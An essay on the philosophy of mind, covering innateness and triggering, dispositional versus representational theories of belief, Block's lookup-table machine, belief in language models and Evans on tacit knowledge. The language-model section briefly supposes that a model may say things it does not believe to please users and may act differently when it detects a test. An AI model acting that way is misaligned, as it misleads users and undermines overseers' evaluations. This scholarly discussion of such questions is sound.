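The boy in the *Meno* does not fit the gout comparison. In the normal course of events he would never have thought about the diagonal, and he had the necessary concepts before Socrates spoke to him. So Stich turns to triggers, and to a suggestion by Chomsky that the mind is like a device that takes in experience and puts out beliefs. If the beliefs contain more information than all the person's experience up to that moment, the device must have supplied the rest:

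innate contribution = information in the belief − information supplied by experience.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the shortest description of a complete grammar takes 10,000 bits, and that a child is born able to acquire only 32 grammars, which differ in the settings of five switches. One switch might decide whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. Since 32 = 2⁵, five yes-or-no answers are enough to select one grammar. The child takes 5 bits from the speech around her and ends up with a grammar of 10,000 bits, so she must have contributed the other 9,995.

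It takes k bits to select one of 2ᵏ equally likely grammars. Suppose a grammar takes 10,000 bits to specify. A child who could acquire 2²⁰⁰⁰ different grammars, all equally likely, would need 2,000 bits from experience and would contribute the other 8,000 herself. A child with no preference among all the 10,000-bit grammars would have to get all 10,000 bits from other people. Innateness is therefore a matter of degree. Dupre's *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny* describes a real dispute of this kind, between linguists who favour triggering models and theorists who think general statistical learning is enough.

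The child needs to use only the five bits, but she hears far more, including thousands of sentences that don't help her choose between grammars. Anyone who measured all the sound she hears would conclude that experience had supplied more than enough information.

Stich raises two difficulties for the comparison. The first is that almost every general belief goes beyond its evidence. Someone who has watched a fair number of armadillos eat may conclude that all armadillos are omnivorous, but the observations entail nothing about other armadillos. By the subtraction above, the belief is partly innate, and so is nearly every other belief about the world. Stich accepts this and says the interesting question is how far each belief is innate.

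Khalidi replies that both sides already accept some inborn ways of generalising from examples, so they set aside what these contribute and argue about the rest. That seems a fair description of the debate, but it means that the disputed innate contribution is smaller than the one the formula gives, and that its size depends on which ways of learning empiricists already accept.

The other difficulty is that logical truths carry no information on the usual measure, which assigns −log₂ p bits to a statement with probability p. A statement with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, while a logical truth has a probability of 1 and carries 0 bits. "Whatever is, is" would then contain nothing beyond what experience supplies, although nativists have treated such truths as their best examples. It is also unclear how to apply the usual measures, which apply to statements, to a belief or a stretch of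 experience. Stich concludes that Chomsky's proposal is still "little more than a metaphor".

### Triggers without a normal upbringing

Khalidi thinks that the metaphor is good enough to use and that nativists should drop the comparison with disease. He points out that researchers often infer innateness from very abnormal conditions. Rats raised in the dark for their first three months avoided an apparent drop when first tested in the light. Young birds of some species develop the adult song even if they grow up alone. These results are impressive because the animals could have learned so little from such upbringings.

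In *Innate Cognitive Capacities* (2007), Khalidi defines a capacity as innate if the organism would show it in conditions that are poor in information compared with the capacity. "Normal" now means only that the organism has what it needs to function, such as food and an undamaged brain. Since the definition concerns what would happen in poor conditions, seeing a capacity appear in a rich environment doesn't by itself show whether it is innate. If someone crushes a glass with a sledgehammer, we can't tell from that alone whether the glass was fragile. Likewise, even if Socrates gave the answer away, the boy might have reached it with less help.

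Khalidi doubts that anyone can measure the information in a capacity, so he relies on comparisons. Suppose that species A needs to hear other birds before it can sing properly, species B sings properly if raised alone but not if deaf, and species C sings properly even if deaf. Species B must need to hear its own voice but does not need other birds to copy. Its song is therefore more innate than A's and less innate than C's.

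The ranking is not always so neat, because a species could develop its song without hearing but not without company. Khalidi responds by specifying which condition the claim concerns, so a song may be innate with respect to isolation but not deafness. He had earlier criticised other accounts for making innateness depend on the choice of environments. His own account also depends on that choice to some extent, though scientists can at least state their choice and argue about it.

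Researchers can't raise children in silence, so they compare the speech children hear with what the children come to know about language. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", the word "one" can stand for "red ball" and not just "ball". Khalidi cites work by Lidz and colleagues, who found that only about 0.2% of such uses in speech to children were informative about the grammar. They concluded that experience triggers this knowledge rather than teaching it. Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Rare examples may be enough for a child who hears a great deal of speech, and a learner like the one Nichols describes could also draw conclusions from what people never say.

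Fiona Cowie, a philosopher who wrote a book-length critique of nativism, objects that needing little input does not make an outcome more fixed. If the boy in the *Meno* has innate beliefs because Socrates supplied so little, those beliefs are also easy to prevent, since without Socrates he would have remained "happily ignorant of geometry". Khalidi answers that Socrates supplied a great deal. He adds that schoolchildren can learn the same geometry from many kinds of lesson, so the outcome may be more fixed than Cowie thinks.

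Cowie's general point holds despite this reply. Khalidi himself suggests that a talent for chess could be largely innate and yet appear only in the few people who get the right training. By contrast, the belief that water quenches thirst appears almost everywhere, but experience supplies most of it. If he is right about these examples, the range of environments in which a belief appears is a poor guide to how much of it is innate.

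### Innateness as what psychology cannot explain

Cowie and Richard Samuels have proposed a different account, called primitivism. On Samuels' version, a psychological structure is innate if a correct psychological theory includes it but no such theory explains how people acquire it. A more basic science, such as neurobiology, may still explain how they do. The account does not involve measuring information.

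The best-known difficulty for this account is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill, which gives anyone who swallows it a command of Latin. Psychology could not explain how the pill works, but nobody would call the resulting knowledge of Latin innate. Samuels excludes such cases by requiring that the person would acquire the structure "in the normal course of events", but that phrase had already caused Stich much trouble. Khalidi also objects that some adolescent depression arises in arguably normal circumstances and has a partly chemical explanation, though not all such depression is innate.

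Khalidi's account of the pill is simpler. A pill that makes a person fluent in Latin must contain information about the language, which makes it a rich input and not a trigger. If it contains none, the information must already have been in the person, and Khalidi is willing to call the capacity innate. This sounds strange because the example supposes that a pill could produce a language without supplying any of it.

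He also argues that triggering falls within psychology. Psychologists want to know how much speech a child must hear, of what kind and at what age. These would be odd questions to study if a trigger were no more closely related to its result than a bump on the head.

In *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, Ritchie thinks primitivism adds nothing useful to the old idea that the innate is whatever people do not learn. If neuroscience turned out to be the science that explains learning, primitivists would have to call everything people learn innate. Ritchie instead proposes that any learning process must receive input from the environment and follow some rule for generalising from it.

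The developing eye shows why Ritchie wants both conditions for learning. In young mammals, spontaneous waves of activity in the retina help sort the connections from the two eyes. The connections change according to a rule that also describes some kinds of learning, but the activity does not come from anything the animal has seen, so Ritchie doesn't count the change as learning. He thinks a trigger fails the other condition, because it produces its result without generalisation from experience. Khalidi's test instead concerns how much information the input supplies.

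### Fodor's triggered concepts

Fodor also distinguished triggering from learning by the kind of process involved, which *50,000 Innate Concepts* describes as "brute-causal" for triggering and "rational-causal" for learning. In learning, the evidence gives the learner some reason for what she acquires. If a child acquired the concept of Saturn on first seeing a swan, only the wiring of her brain could explain it, so Fodor would not call it learning.

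Fodor used the contrast between learning a concept and having it triggered to argue that people learn hardly any of their concepts. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out several versions of the argument. Suppose a psychologist shows people various objects, some of which are "daxes", and they work out that a dax is anything small or red. To test that hypothesis, they must already have been able to think of things as small or red. The experiment therefore taught them which concept goes with the word, but did not give them the concept. Fodor once allowed that people might learn a complex concept by putting it together from simpler ones. But he argued that most concepts with a single word, such as "carburetor", can't be defined in simpler terms, so people can't learn them. In 2008 he extended the argument to complex concepts as well.

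If experience merely triggers concepts, any experience could have triggered the concept of a doorknob, so it is puzzling that people usually get it from doorknobs. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, responds that Fodor left out a kind of process she calls "intelligible-causal". Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people do not generally acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but says that the experience that leads to a concept is not arbitrary and that the mind processes that experience.

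In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis describe how a child could acquire the concept of a dog. Children tend to sort things by shape and to assume that animals of one kind share some hidden nature. A child who meets a dog for the first time might notice the unfamiliar shape, form a new mental symbol for animals like that, and gradually come to use it for dogs in general. Meeting the dog would then do more than trigger a ready-made concept, even though the child would not have confirmed a definition.

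In a more general reply to Fodor, Rule and Piantadosi accept that "carburetor" may have no definition in terms of other concepts, but argue that the concept must still have parts. A text file, for example, is made of bits rather than smaller text files. If the mind is a computer, its concepts could likewise consist of simple computations that are not themselves concepts, and people could learn new concepts by combining these computations.

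They also think Fodor was wrong to ignore limits on memory. They argue that a human mind with unlimited time and memory could already express any computation, so no new concept could add to its powers. Real minds are more limited. Suppose someone can combine at most five symbols at once. She can't think of a concept with six parts, but if she learns to treat two groups of three as single units, she can combine the two units and think of it. This could be real learning even though she had all six parts from the start.

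Their last proposal is that having a concept is a matter of degree. If T(c) is the information needed to specify a concept c, and R(c) is the information that a learner must take from the environment to select it, then

degree of possession = T(c) − R(c).

They illustrate this with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor can display the book only if someone types it in, so nearly all the information comes from the typist. A program with a single button that displays the whole book must already contain it. A third program has an unlabelled button for each of the nineteen chapters. The user has to press them in the right order, and there are 19! possible orders, so the user supplies log₂ 19! ≈ 57 bits and the program contains the rest. All three programs can display the same texts, but they contain very different amounts of *The Hobbit*.

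Learning can change R(c). If a learner gives a concept a probability of 1/1024, selecting it takes 10 bits, but if evidence raises the probability to 1/2, selecting it takes only one. Fodor said that such evidence changes only what people believe about concepts they already have, but on Rule and Piantadosi's measure, the learner now has 9 more bits of the concept.

A follower of Fodor could answer that Rule and Piantadosi have changed the meaning of "having" a concept. On one reading of Fodor, a person already has every concept that her mind could express, and learning only makes some of them easier to use. Rule and Piantadosi quote the psychologist Susan Carey's reply that this is true but empty, since even the firmest opponent of nativism would accept it. Locke made much the same complaint about innate capacities. Rule and Piantadosi's reply therefore counts against the claim that people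 never learn a concept like "carburetor", but it doesn't refute Fodor's narrower point that nobody can test a hypothesis that their mind cannot express.

### Telling a trigger from a lesson

Fodor's distinction and the comparison of information can give different answers about what counts as a trigger. A child who sets five switches by attending to what people say takes very little from her experience, but she uses it as evidence. The Latin pill supplies a whole language without giving the person who takes it any evidence. Here, a trigger means a cue that supplies little or none of the content, so the speech that sets the switches is a trigger, whether or not the child reasons her way to the settings, and the pill is not.

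The cue alone doesn't show how much of the resulting knowledge it supplied. Suppose a child receives the message "01101", one digit for each switch. This specifies a complete grammar if the child can acquire only 32 grammars, but leaves almost all of the grammar unspecified if the child is open to every 10,000-bit grammar. To call the message a trigger, a researcher must already know which grammars the child could have acquired, which is largely what nativists and empiricists disagree about.

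Varying the cue helps show how much of the result came from experience. Very different experiences that all lead to the same result can't have supplied much of it, but if the results differ, the experiences supplied at least enough information to choose between them. Rule and Piantadosi describe experiments on indigo buntings, which migrate at night and learn from the sky where north is. Birds that never see the stars don't develop the ability, and birds that grow up under a planetarium's false sky can be permanently disoriented. The sky therefore supplies some of the content. But if a bird had to pick one star out of about a thousand, it would need only about 10 bits, and the rest of its skill in using that star would have to come from elsewhere.

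So researchers can tell a trigger from a lesson when they can control what the learner experiences, or when the difference in information is very large. Socrates' single conversation with the boy is much weaker evidence.

Even a clear trigger does not show that the knowledge is innate. The history question about Queen Elizabeth was close to a pure trigger for Kate, but she had learned the date. Chomsky's comparison avoids mistaking learned knowledge for innate knowledge because it includes all of a person's experience since birth, whereas Rule and Piantadosi's measure describes only what the learner has now.

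The comparison also does not settle what form the knowledge takes. If a child contributes 9,995 bits of her grammar, she might have rules stored in her mind, or the way her brain grows might prevent her from acquiring any other kind of grammar. Rule and Piantadosi mention both possibilities. The veins in Leibniz's marble guide the sculptor without representing a statue, and whatever guides the child might work the same way.

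## Whether belief is more than a pattern of dispositions

The question whether anything inside a person represents what she knows also arises for beliefs that nobody thinks are innate, such as the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Representationalists hold that someone who believes this has an inner representation with that content that plays the right causal role in her thinking. Dispositionalists hold that she has the right pattern of dispositions, whatever her inner workings. Both sides expect her to go to the fridge when she wants a beer. Representationalists think her belief causes this tendency, while dispositionalists think the tendency is part of the belief.

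### The stereotype of a belief

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to character traits. To be hot-tempered is just to have dispositions such as getting angry at small provocations and calming down slowly. He calls such a cluster of dispositions a stereotype, and he includes dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, offering beer to a thirsty guest, concluding that there is something in the fridge, and feeling surprised if the beer is gone. A person has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and how close the match must be depends on the context.

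The dispositions that go with a belief hold only when other things are equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may tell a guest that he has none. Schwitzgebel excuses this because Joe departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of situations and would still be surprised to find his beer missing. If Joe denied having beer for no reason, we would naturally conclude that he didn't know about it. Kate's panic in her history test is the same kind of excuse.

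This account suits cases in which someone seems to be between believing something and not believing it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, retell several of Schwitzgebel's examples before criticising him. In one, a man had a university friend named Konstantin. After twenty years he can recall the name only with effort, and after forty he may need to see it in a list. In another, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work will close, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual. Schwitzgebel argues that a representation is either in the mind or not, so representationalists must say that each case has a definite answer, even if it is hidden. For a dispositionalist, once we have described what Ben is and is not disposed to do, there is nothing more to find out about whether he believes the bridge is closed.

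Representationalists also have to say which contents a person stores. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than nine. It is less clear whether she believes that there are fewer than 127, or that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that a mind could store a huge number of nearly redundant representations of the same situation, and that representationalists struggle to say which it stores and which one causes a particular action. When a woman gets up to fetch a beer, the cause might be "there is beer in the fridge", "there is lager in the fridge" or "there is beer in the kitchen". Representationalists usually reply that she stores a few of these and quickly derives the others when she needs them. Schwitzgebel's *Representational Realism and the Problem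 of Tacit Belief* (2025) attacks a view he calls "industrial-strength representationalism", which allows for such "tacit" beliefs. Its defenders still have to say which beliefs are tacit and which are stored.

### What stored representations could explain

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, reply that experiments could settle this. Retrieving a stored representation should usually take less time than retrieving one and then drawing an inference from it:

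time to answer = time to retrieve + time to infer + time to respond,

where the time to infer is zero for a stored belief. Someone who has stored only "there are eight planets" should therefore agree to that faster than to "there are fewer than 127 planets". The comparison needs care, because a person may take longer to retrieve an old password than to work out that there are more atoms than presidents named Bush. Response times alone can't always separate a quick inference from a slow retrieval.

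They explain the in-between cases by separating storage from access. The name "Konstantin" may still be in memory even though fewer and fewer cues bring it out. People may also store conflicting beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could believe all three because he had not put them together. Moore and Botterill suggest that Ben stored the news about the bridge but drove out of habit, and they accept that there may be no clear answer about what he "really" believes. Both theories can describe such cases, so the cases are weak evidence for either theory over the other.

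Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's positive argument is that people acquire and change beliefs in regular ways that representations explain and dispositions do not. In one card-sorting experiment, people told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the same cards described as "not diamonds and not hearts". The slower group's belief about the task contained two negations, so when they saw a spade they had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart". A dispositionalist could say that believing the negative instruction includes a disposition to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why the sorting is slow.

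Other evidence comes from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people feel when they meet evidence against something they believe. In a 1959 study, participants did a boring task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell other people that it was fun. Some were paid $20 to lie and others $1. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more. On the usual explanation, only $20 was a good enough reason to lie, so the people who lied for $1 had evidence that they were bad. They escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun and that they therefore hadn't lied.

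The card experiment is the better evidence for representations, because its result depends on how the content is structured. If a negation slows someone down, something inside her probably corresponds to it. But the participants had just heard the instruction in words, and people may store a long-held belief, such as one about planets, in some other form. The dissonance experiment shows that beliefs change in a regular way, but a dispositionalist can describe the same change as one set of dispositions changing in response to another.

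Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (2025), accepts that some inner architecture produces a person's dispositions and does not object to studying it, but he denies that the architecture is the belief. He imagines an alien whose insides are as different from a human's as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. If philosophers reserved "belief" for creatures with human machinery, people would soon want another word for what humans and the alien have in common. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give such intuitions less weight because they expect psychology to overturn some of what people ordinarily say about belief.

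Moore and Botterill defend a broader kind of representationalism. They think the common picture of beliefs as sentences in a box is misleading, because people also store information as maps, images, sounds and smells. A woman can recognise her friend's face, but any description she gave of it would fit many other people. The broader view makes representationalism more plausible for animals and for much of human memory. It also makes the card experiment less useful as a general argument, because a picture of a face contains no negations.

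Their main objection to Schwitzgebel is that most beliefs don't incline people to do anything in particular. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or get up, depending on whether she has a train to catch. Socrates drank from a cup that he believed contained hemlock. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena also has no obvious stereotype, apart from saying so when asked.

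Schwitzgebel can answer that the stereotype includes what a person would do if she had other desires. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might wear them to put off a suitor, and he counts her disposition to do so as part of the belief. But then the list of dispositions is endless, and the only obvious thing uniting them is the content of the belief. Moore and Botterill compare this to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes with each means of transport.

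### Why a basis is not an inscription

Beliefs help cause what people do, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that dispositions can. Fragility alone doesn't break a glass, since something has to hit it. A dispositionalist might reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this underlying cause can't be a kind of brain state, because researchers have found no general match between beliefs and kinds of brain state. That leaves a psychological state, and the only candidates they see are representations. If they are right, dispositionalism either fails to explain action or turns into representationalism.

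This argument moves too quickly, because a disposition can have a physical basis without being inscribed in it. Glass breaks when struck because its atoms can't easily slide past one another as those in a metal do, so a tiny crack opened by the blow keeps going. No part of this explanation is an instruction to break. A player piano is disposed to play a certain tune when someone works the pedals, but its paper roll has a hole for each note, and moving one hole changes one note. The tune is inscribed on the roll because parts of the roll correspond to parts of the tune and the mechanism reads them.

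To show that a belief is more like the piano roll than the glass, a researcher would have to show that features of its physical basis stand for features of its content, and that the rest of the system uses them accordingly. It would not be enough to find the basis, or to alter it and see the behaviour change. Manufacturers change how glass behaves when they toughen it by heating it and cooling it quickly, but they do so without editing any instructions in the glass.

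Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have evidence of this more demanding kind. Unlike fragility, beliefs combine in reasoning. Someone who believes that tigers are striped, and then learns that an animal is a tiger, can conclude that it is striped. In one experiment, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the researchers then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This sped up their responses to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. This difference would be expected if the mind applied a rule of inference to the form of the sentence. It is much stronger support for inscription than the general point that every disposition needs a cause.

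### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that if two systems have the same dispositions but different inner workings, one could be intelligent while the other is not. He imagined a machine that can hold a conversation of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers start with every possible conversation of that length and store those in which the machine's side would seem sensible. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

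Nobody could build this machine. If the judge types 500 words and has just ten sensible choices for each, the table must cover 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the machine is conceivable, and it would do as well as a person in any hour-long conversation just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

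The machine stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in an enormous number of conversations, but the copies are independent. If an engineer changed "Paris" to "Lyon" in one conversation, the machine would still print "Paris" in all the others. A representationalist can therefore accept that the machine stores the sentence but deny that it believes anything about Paris, because no single stored item affects all its answers on the subject, as a piece of tacit knowledge would.

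The lookup-table machine is a serious problem for versions of dispositionalism that count only outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. A lookup table presumably has none, so he can call the machine an in-between case at best. If it also had the right experiences, he would have to call it a believer, however it worked inside.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed with Block that the machine is not intelligent, but argued that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows this. It gives only answers that its programmers supplied in advance, like a man who woos someone with poetry a friend is whispering to him. This argument works only if the origin of an answer counts as part of the behaviour. If behaviour means only what the machine prints in response to each input, nothing in the conversation distinguishes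 it from an intelligent person.

### Beliefs in language models

A language model is not a lookup table of all possible conversations, because its weights could hold only a tiny fraction of them. Whether it has beliefs is a philosophical question that also matters in practice, because people want to know if they can trust what it tells them.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers can read and change anything the model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation that marks a sentence as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four conditions for calling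 such a representation belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent and does not change when someone rewords a sentence | If it gives a sentence a probability of 0.9, it gives the negation about 0.1 |
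| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | A method that works for cities also works for numbers |
| Use | It affects the output as a belief would | If researchers change "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model recommends something else for the rain |

Accuracy is not enough by itself because other properties often correlate with truth. On a list of well-known facts, a probe that seems to detect truth might be detecting what most people believe. Some truth probes have also failed on sentences unlike those they were trained on. Coherence doesn't fully solve this, since what most people believe may also be fairly consistent. The toughened glass could not meet the condition of use, which requires the output to change in the particular way that a false belief would change it.

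The uniformity requirement is easier to question. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because researchers could hardly use a representation that took a different form for every subject. They accept that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. If people store some beliefs as maps and others as sentences, they don't have a uniform format either.

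Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, separate the question of whether models have representations from whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think models have representations on all the main theories of representation, and suggest that standing representations would be in a model's weights and active ones in its activations. They leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents now divide large jobs into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails, behavior that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set the goals, the agents may start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies that don't add up to one set of desires.

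They consider instability the most serious threat, because a small change in wording can greatly change what a model does. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. This may be true, but without independent evidence of what the model believes, it could explain away any inconsistency.

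Schwitzgebel bases his own verdict mostly on consistency. He thinks that full belief requires conscious experience, and he expects people to go on disagreeing about whether AI systems have any. He therefore defines "belief*", which requires only the behavioural side of belief. A model believes* that P if it

- consistently outputs P when someone asks,
- often brings in P where it is relevant,
- rarely denies P or claims not to know,
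- usually draws the obvious conclusions from P, and
- keeps these dispositions unless it gets evidence against P.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, but then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time probably had no belief* about this, though they might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced them, so his examples show little about current systems, but anyone can repeat the test. Block's machine would pass it easily, as long as the conversation was no longer than the ones it stores.

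Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that inspecting a model's insides cannot replace watching what it does in many different settings. They ask how a probe could tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes. For example, a lawyer might accept during a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance, like belief, guides action, has to be fairly consistent and can concern any subject, so many of the same representations could meet the conditions for both. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To find out which state a model is in, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how it responds.

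They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. A case from neuroscience illustrates why behaviour matters. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers first studied them with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish catch prey, the researchers realised that prey affect only a small part of the field. When they tried similarly localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

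This is a good argument against relying on probes tested only on fixed lists of true and false sentences. It doesn't show that behaviour is enough, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. Researchers could combine the two methods by running a probe while varying the stakes. If the model's actions changed but the probe's reading did not, the probe would be more likely to have found a belief than something the model merely accepts.

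### What would count against each view

In a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel said that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found the particular structure a person has when she believes, say, that her daughter is at school. His later example of the alien gives him a reason to keep dispositionalism even then. If the alien can have the belief without any human structure, finding the structure in humans would show only how humans come to have the right dispositions.

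Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument is explanatory, so it would fail if psychologists could explain how beliefs form, combine and change without representations. It would also be weaker if careful experiments never found the difference in speed that they predict between stored and inferred beliefs. Frise (2018) argues in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* that research on memory already counts against their view, because memory does not store the representations that stored beliefs would need. If that is right and belief requires such representations, Kate has no belief about when Queen Elizabeth died except while she is thinking about it.

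Herrmann and Levinstein accept that researchers may find no representation in language models that meets their conditions, and say that crediting the models with beliefs would then be much less helpful. For Schwitzgebel, a model that kept contradicting itself about Paris would not even have a belief* about it, whatever a probe found inside the model. Friedman and Duede's claim about probes would be hard to defend if a probe could show, before anyone had observed the model in a range of settings, which of the model's commitments would change with new evidence and which would change only with the stakes.

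## Tacit knowledge as a common cause of many responses

In the 1960s Chomsky proposed that speakers tacitly know the rules of grammar that they follow but cannot state. Such tacit knowledge is an internal state that causes a whole family of responses, as a stored rule would, but without explicitly representing the rule. Such states, if people have them, fall between the stored representations that representationalists look for and mere tendencies to respond.

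The philosopher W. V. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules a speaker tacitly knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes his example of two Danish schools. Boys at one learn English from an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin, and boys at the other learn it from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, so all the boys end up sounding alike. Quine says that both grammars fit every boy's behaviour, but each guides only half of the boys.

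The boys' lessons show which grammar guides which boy. Native speakers had no such lessons and can't say which rules they use. If two sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, it is hard to see what could make it true that she follows one and not the other. Perhaps she follows neither, just as a cyclist's path round a corner fits a complicated set of equations though she doesn't need to know any physics to stay upright.

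Fodor suggested in 1968 that if the machine that best imitates a skill works by following certain instructions, then people with the skill tacitly know those instructions, because similar effects have similar causes. This doesn't answer Quine, since one machine could use the Latin grammar and another Jespersen's, and both would produce the same English.

### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge*, approached the problem through a small language with ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* means "bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

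A theory of meaning for this language starts from basic statements, or axioms, and derives from them the condition under which each sentence is true. One such theory has 100 axioms and simply lists the answers:

- *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.
- *Fb* is true if and only if Harry is bald.
- And so on, for the other 98 sentences.

Another theory has 21 axioms and builds the sentences from their parts:

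- *a* denotes John (and nine more axioms for the other names).
- *F* applies to a thing if and only if it is bald (and nine more for the other predicates).
- A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name denotes.

A theory with 20 axioms keeps the ten for names but drops the general rule for combining names with predicates. Instead, each predicate axiom includes the rule for its own predicate. By the axiom for *F*, *F* followed by a name is true if and only if whatever the name denotes is bald.

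All three theories give the same meaning to every sentence. In the 21-axiom theory, for example, *a* denotes John, and *F* applies to him if and only if he is bald, so *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. Asking a speaker what each of the 100 sentences means therefore can't show which theory describes her.

| Theory | Axioms needed to understand *Fa* | Sentences lost with one axiom |
|---|---|---|
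| 100 axioms | One | 1 |
| 20 axioms | Two, for *a* and for *F* | 10 |
| 21 axioms | Three, for *a*, for *F* and for combining them | 10, or all 100 if the lost axiom is the rule of combination |

Evans proposed that tacitly knowing a theory of meaning is having a set of dispositions, one for each expression that the theory treats separately. Roughly, a speaker tacitly knows that *a* denotes John if and only if she has a disposition of this form:

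Suppose a listener tacitly knows that a predicate Φ applies to whatever is ψ. If she hears Φ*a*, where *a* names John, she judges that the utterance is true if and only if John is ψ. This holds for any predicate Φ and any property ψ.

Evans used "disposition" to mean the underlying state that causes a regular pattern of judgements, not just the pattern itself. A speaker who fits the 100-axiom theory has 100 separate states, one for each sentence, while a speaker who builds sentences from parts has 20. Each sentence the second speaker hears activates two of her states, and each state helps to explain how she reacts to ten sentences. This answers Quine's question, because the number of states that cause a speaker's judgements, and which judgements share a cause, determine which theory is true of her.

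### Learning, loss and revision

Nobody can yet find these states by looking at a brain, but Evans thought that how people gain and lose a language would be strong evidence about them. Ten sentences, such as *Fa*, *Gb* and *Hc*, can include every word once. After learning those ten, a learner who has a separate state for each word, and who can tell which word contributed what, should understand the other 90 as soon as she hears them, while a learner with a separate state for each sentence would still have to learn all 90.

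This evidence is limited because it concerns how the speaker learned, not how she understands sentences now. A learner might use rules and then discard them, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such rules to training wheels. A person could work out the 90 sentences from their parts and then remember each one whole.

What a speaker loses is better evidence about her present state. If an illness destroys her state for *a*, she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain *a*. If it destroys her states for both *a* and *F*, she should lose 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 sentences, since *Fa* contains both. If she had 100 separate states, one for each sentence, there would be no particular reason for her to lose *Fa* and *Fb* together.

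Martin Davies, a philosopher who developed Evans's account, saw that patterns of loss can mislead too. The philosopher Tim Thornton retells his counterexample in a blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). Davies imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of all 100 sentences in a memory with ten rows and ten columns, whose cells are kept alive by two kinds of nutrient. If the supply to one row or column fails, the speaker forgets ten sentences that share a word, just as she would if she had lost a state for that word. But each cell stores a separate sentence, and the cells in that row or column share only a nutrient supply.

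Davies's remedy was to look at revision as well. Suppose the speaker learns from the circumstances in which she hears *Fa* that *a* now stands for Jack instead of John. If a single state for *a* lies behind all ten sentences, changing it changes the meaning she gives to all of them. If she has the memory with rows and columns, she corrects only the cell for *Fa*. The nutrients keep the cells alive but are not sensitive to what the cells contain, so the other nine still contain sentences about John.

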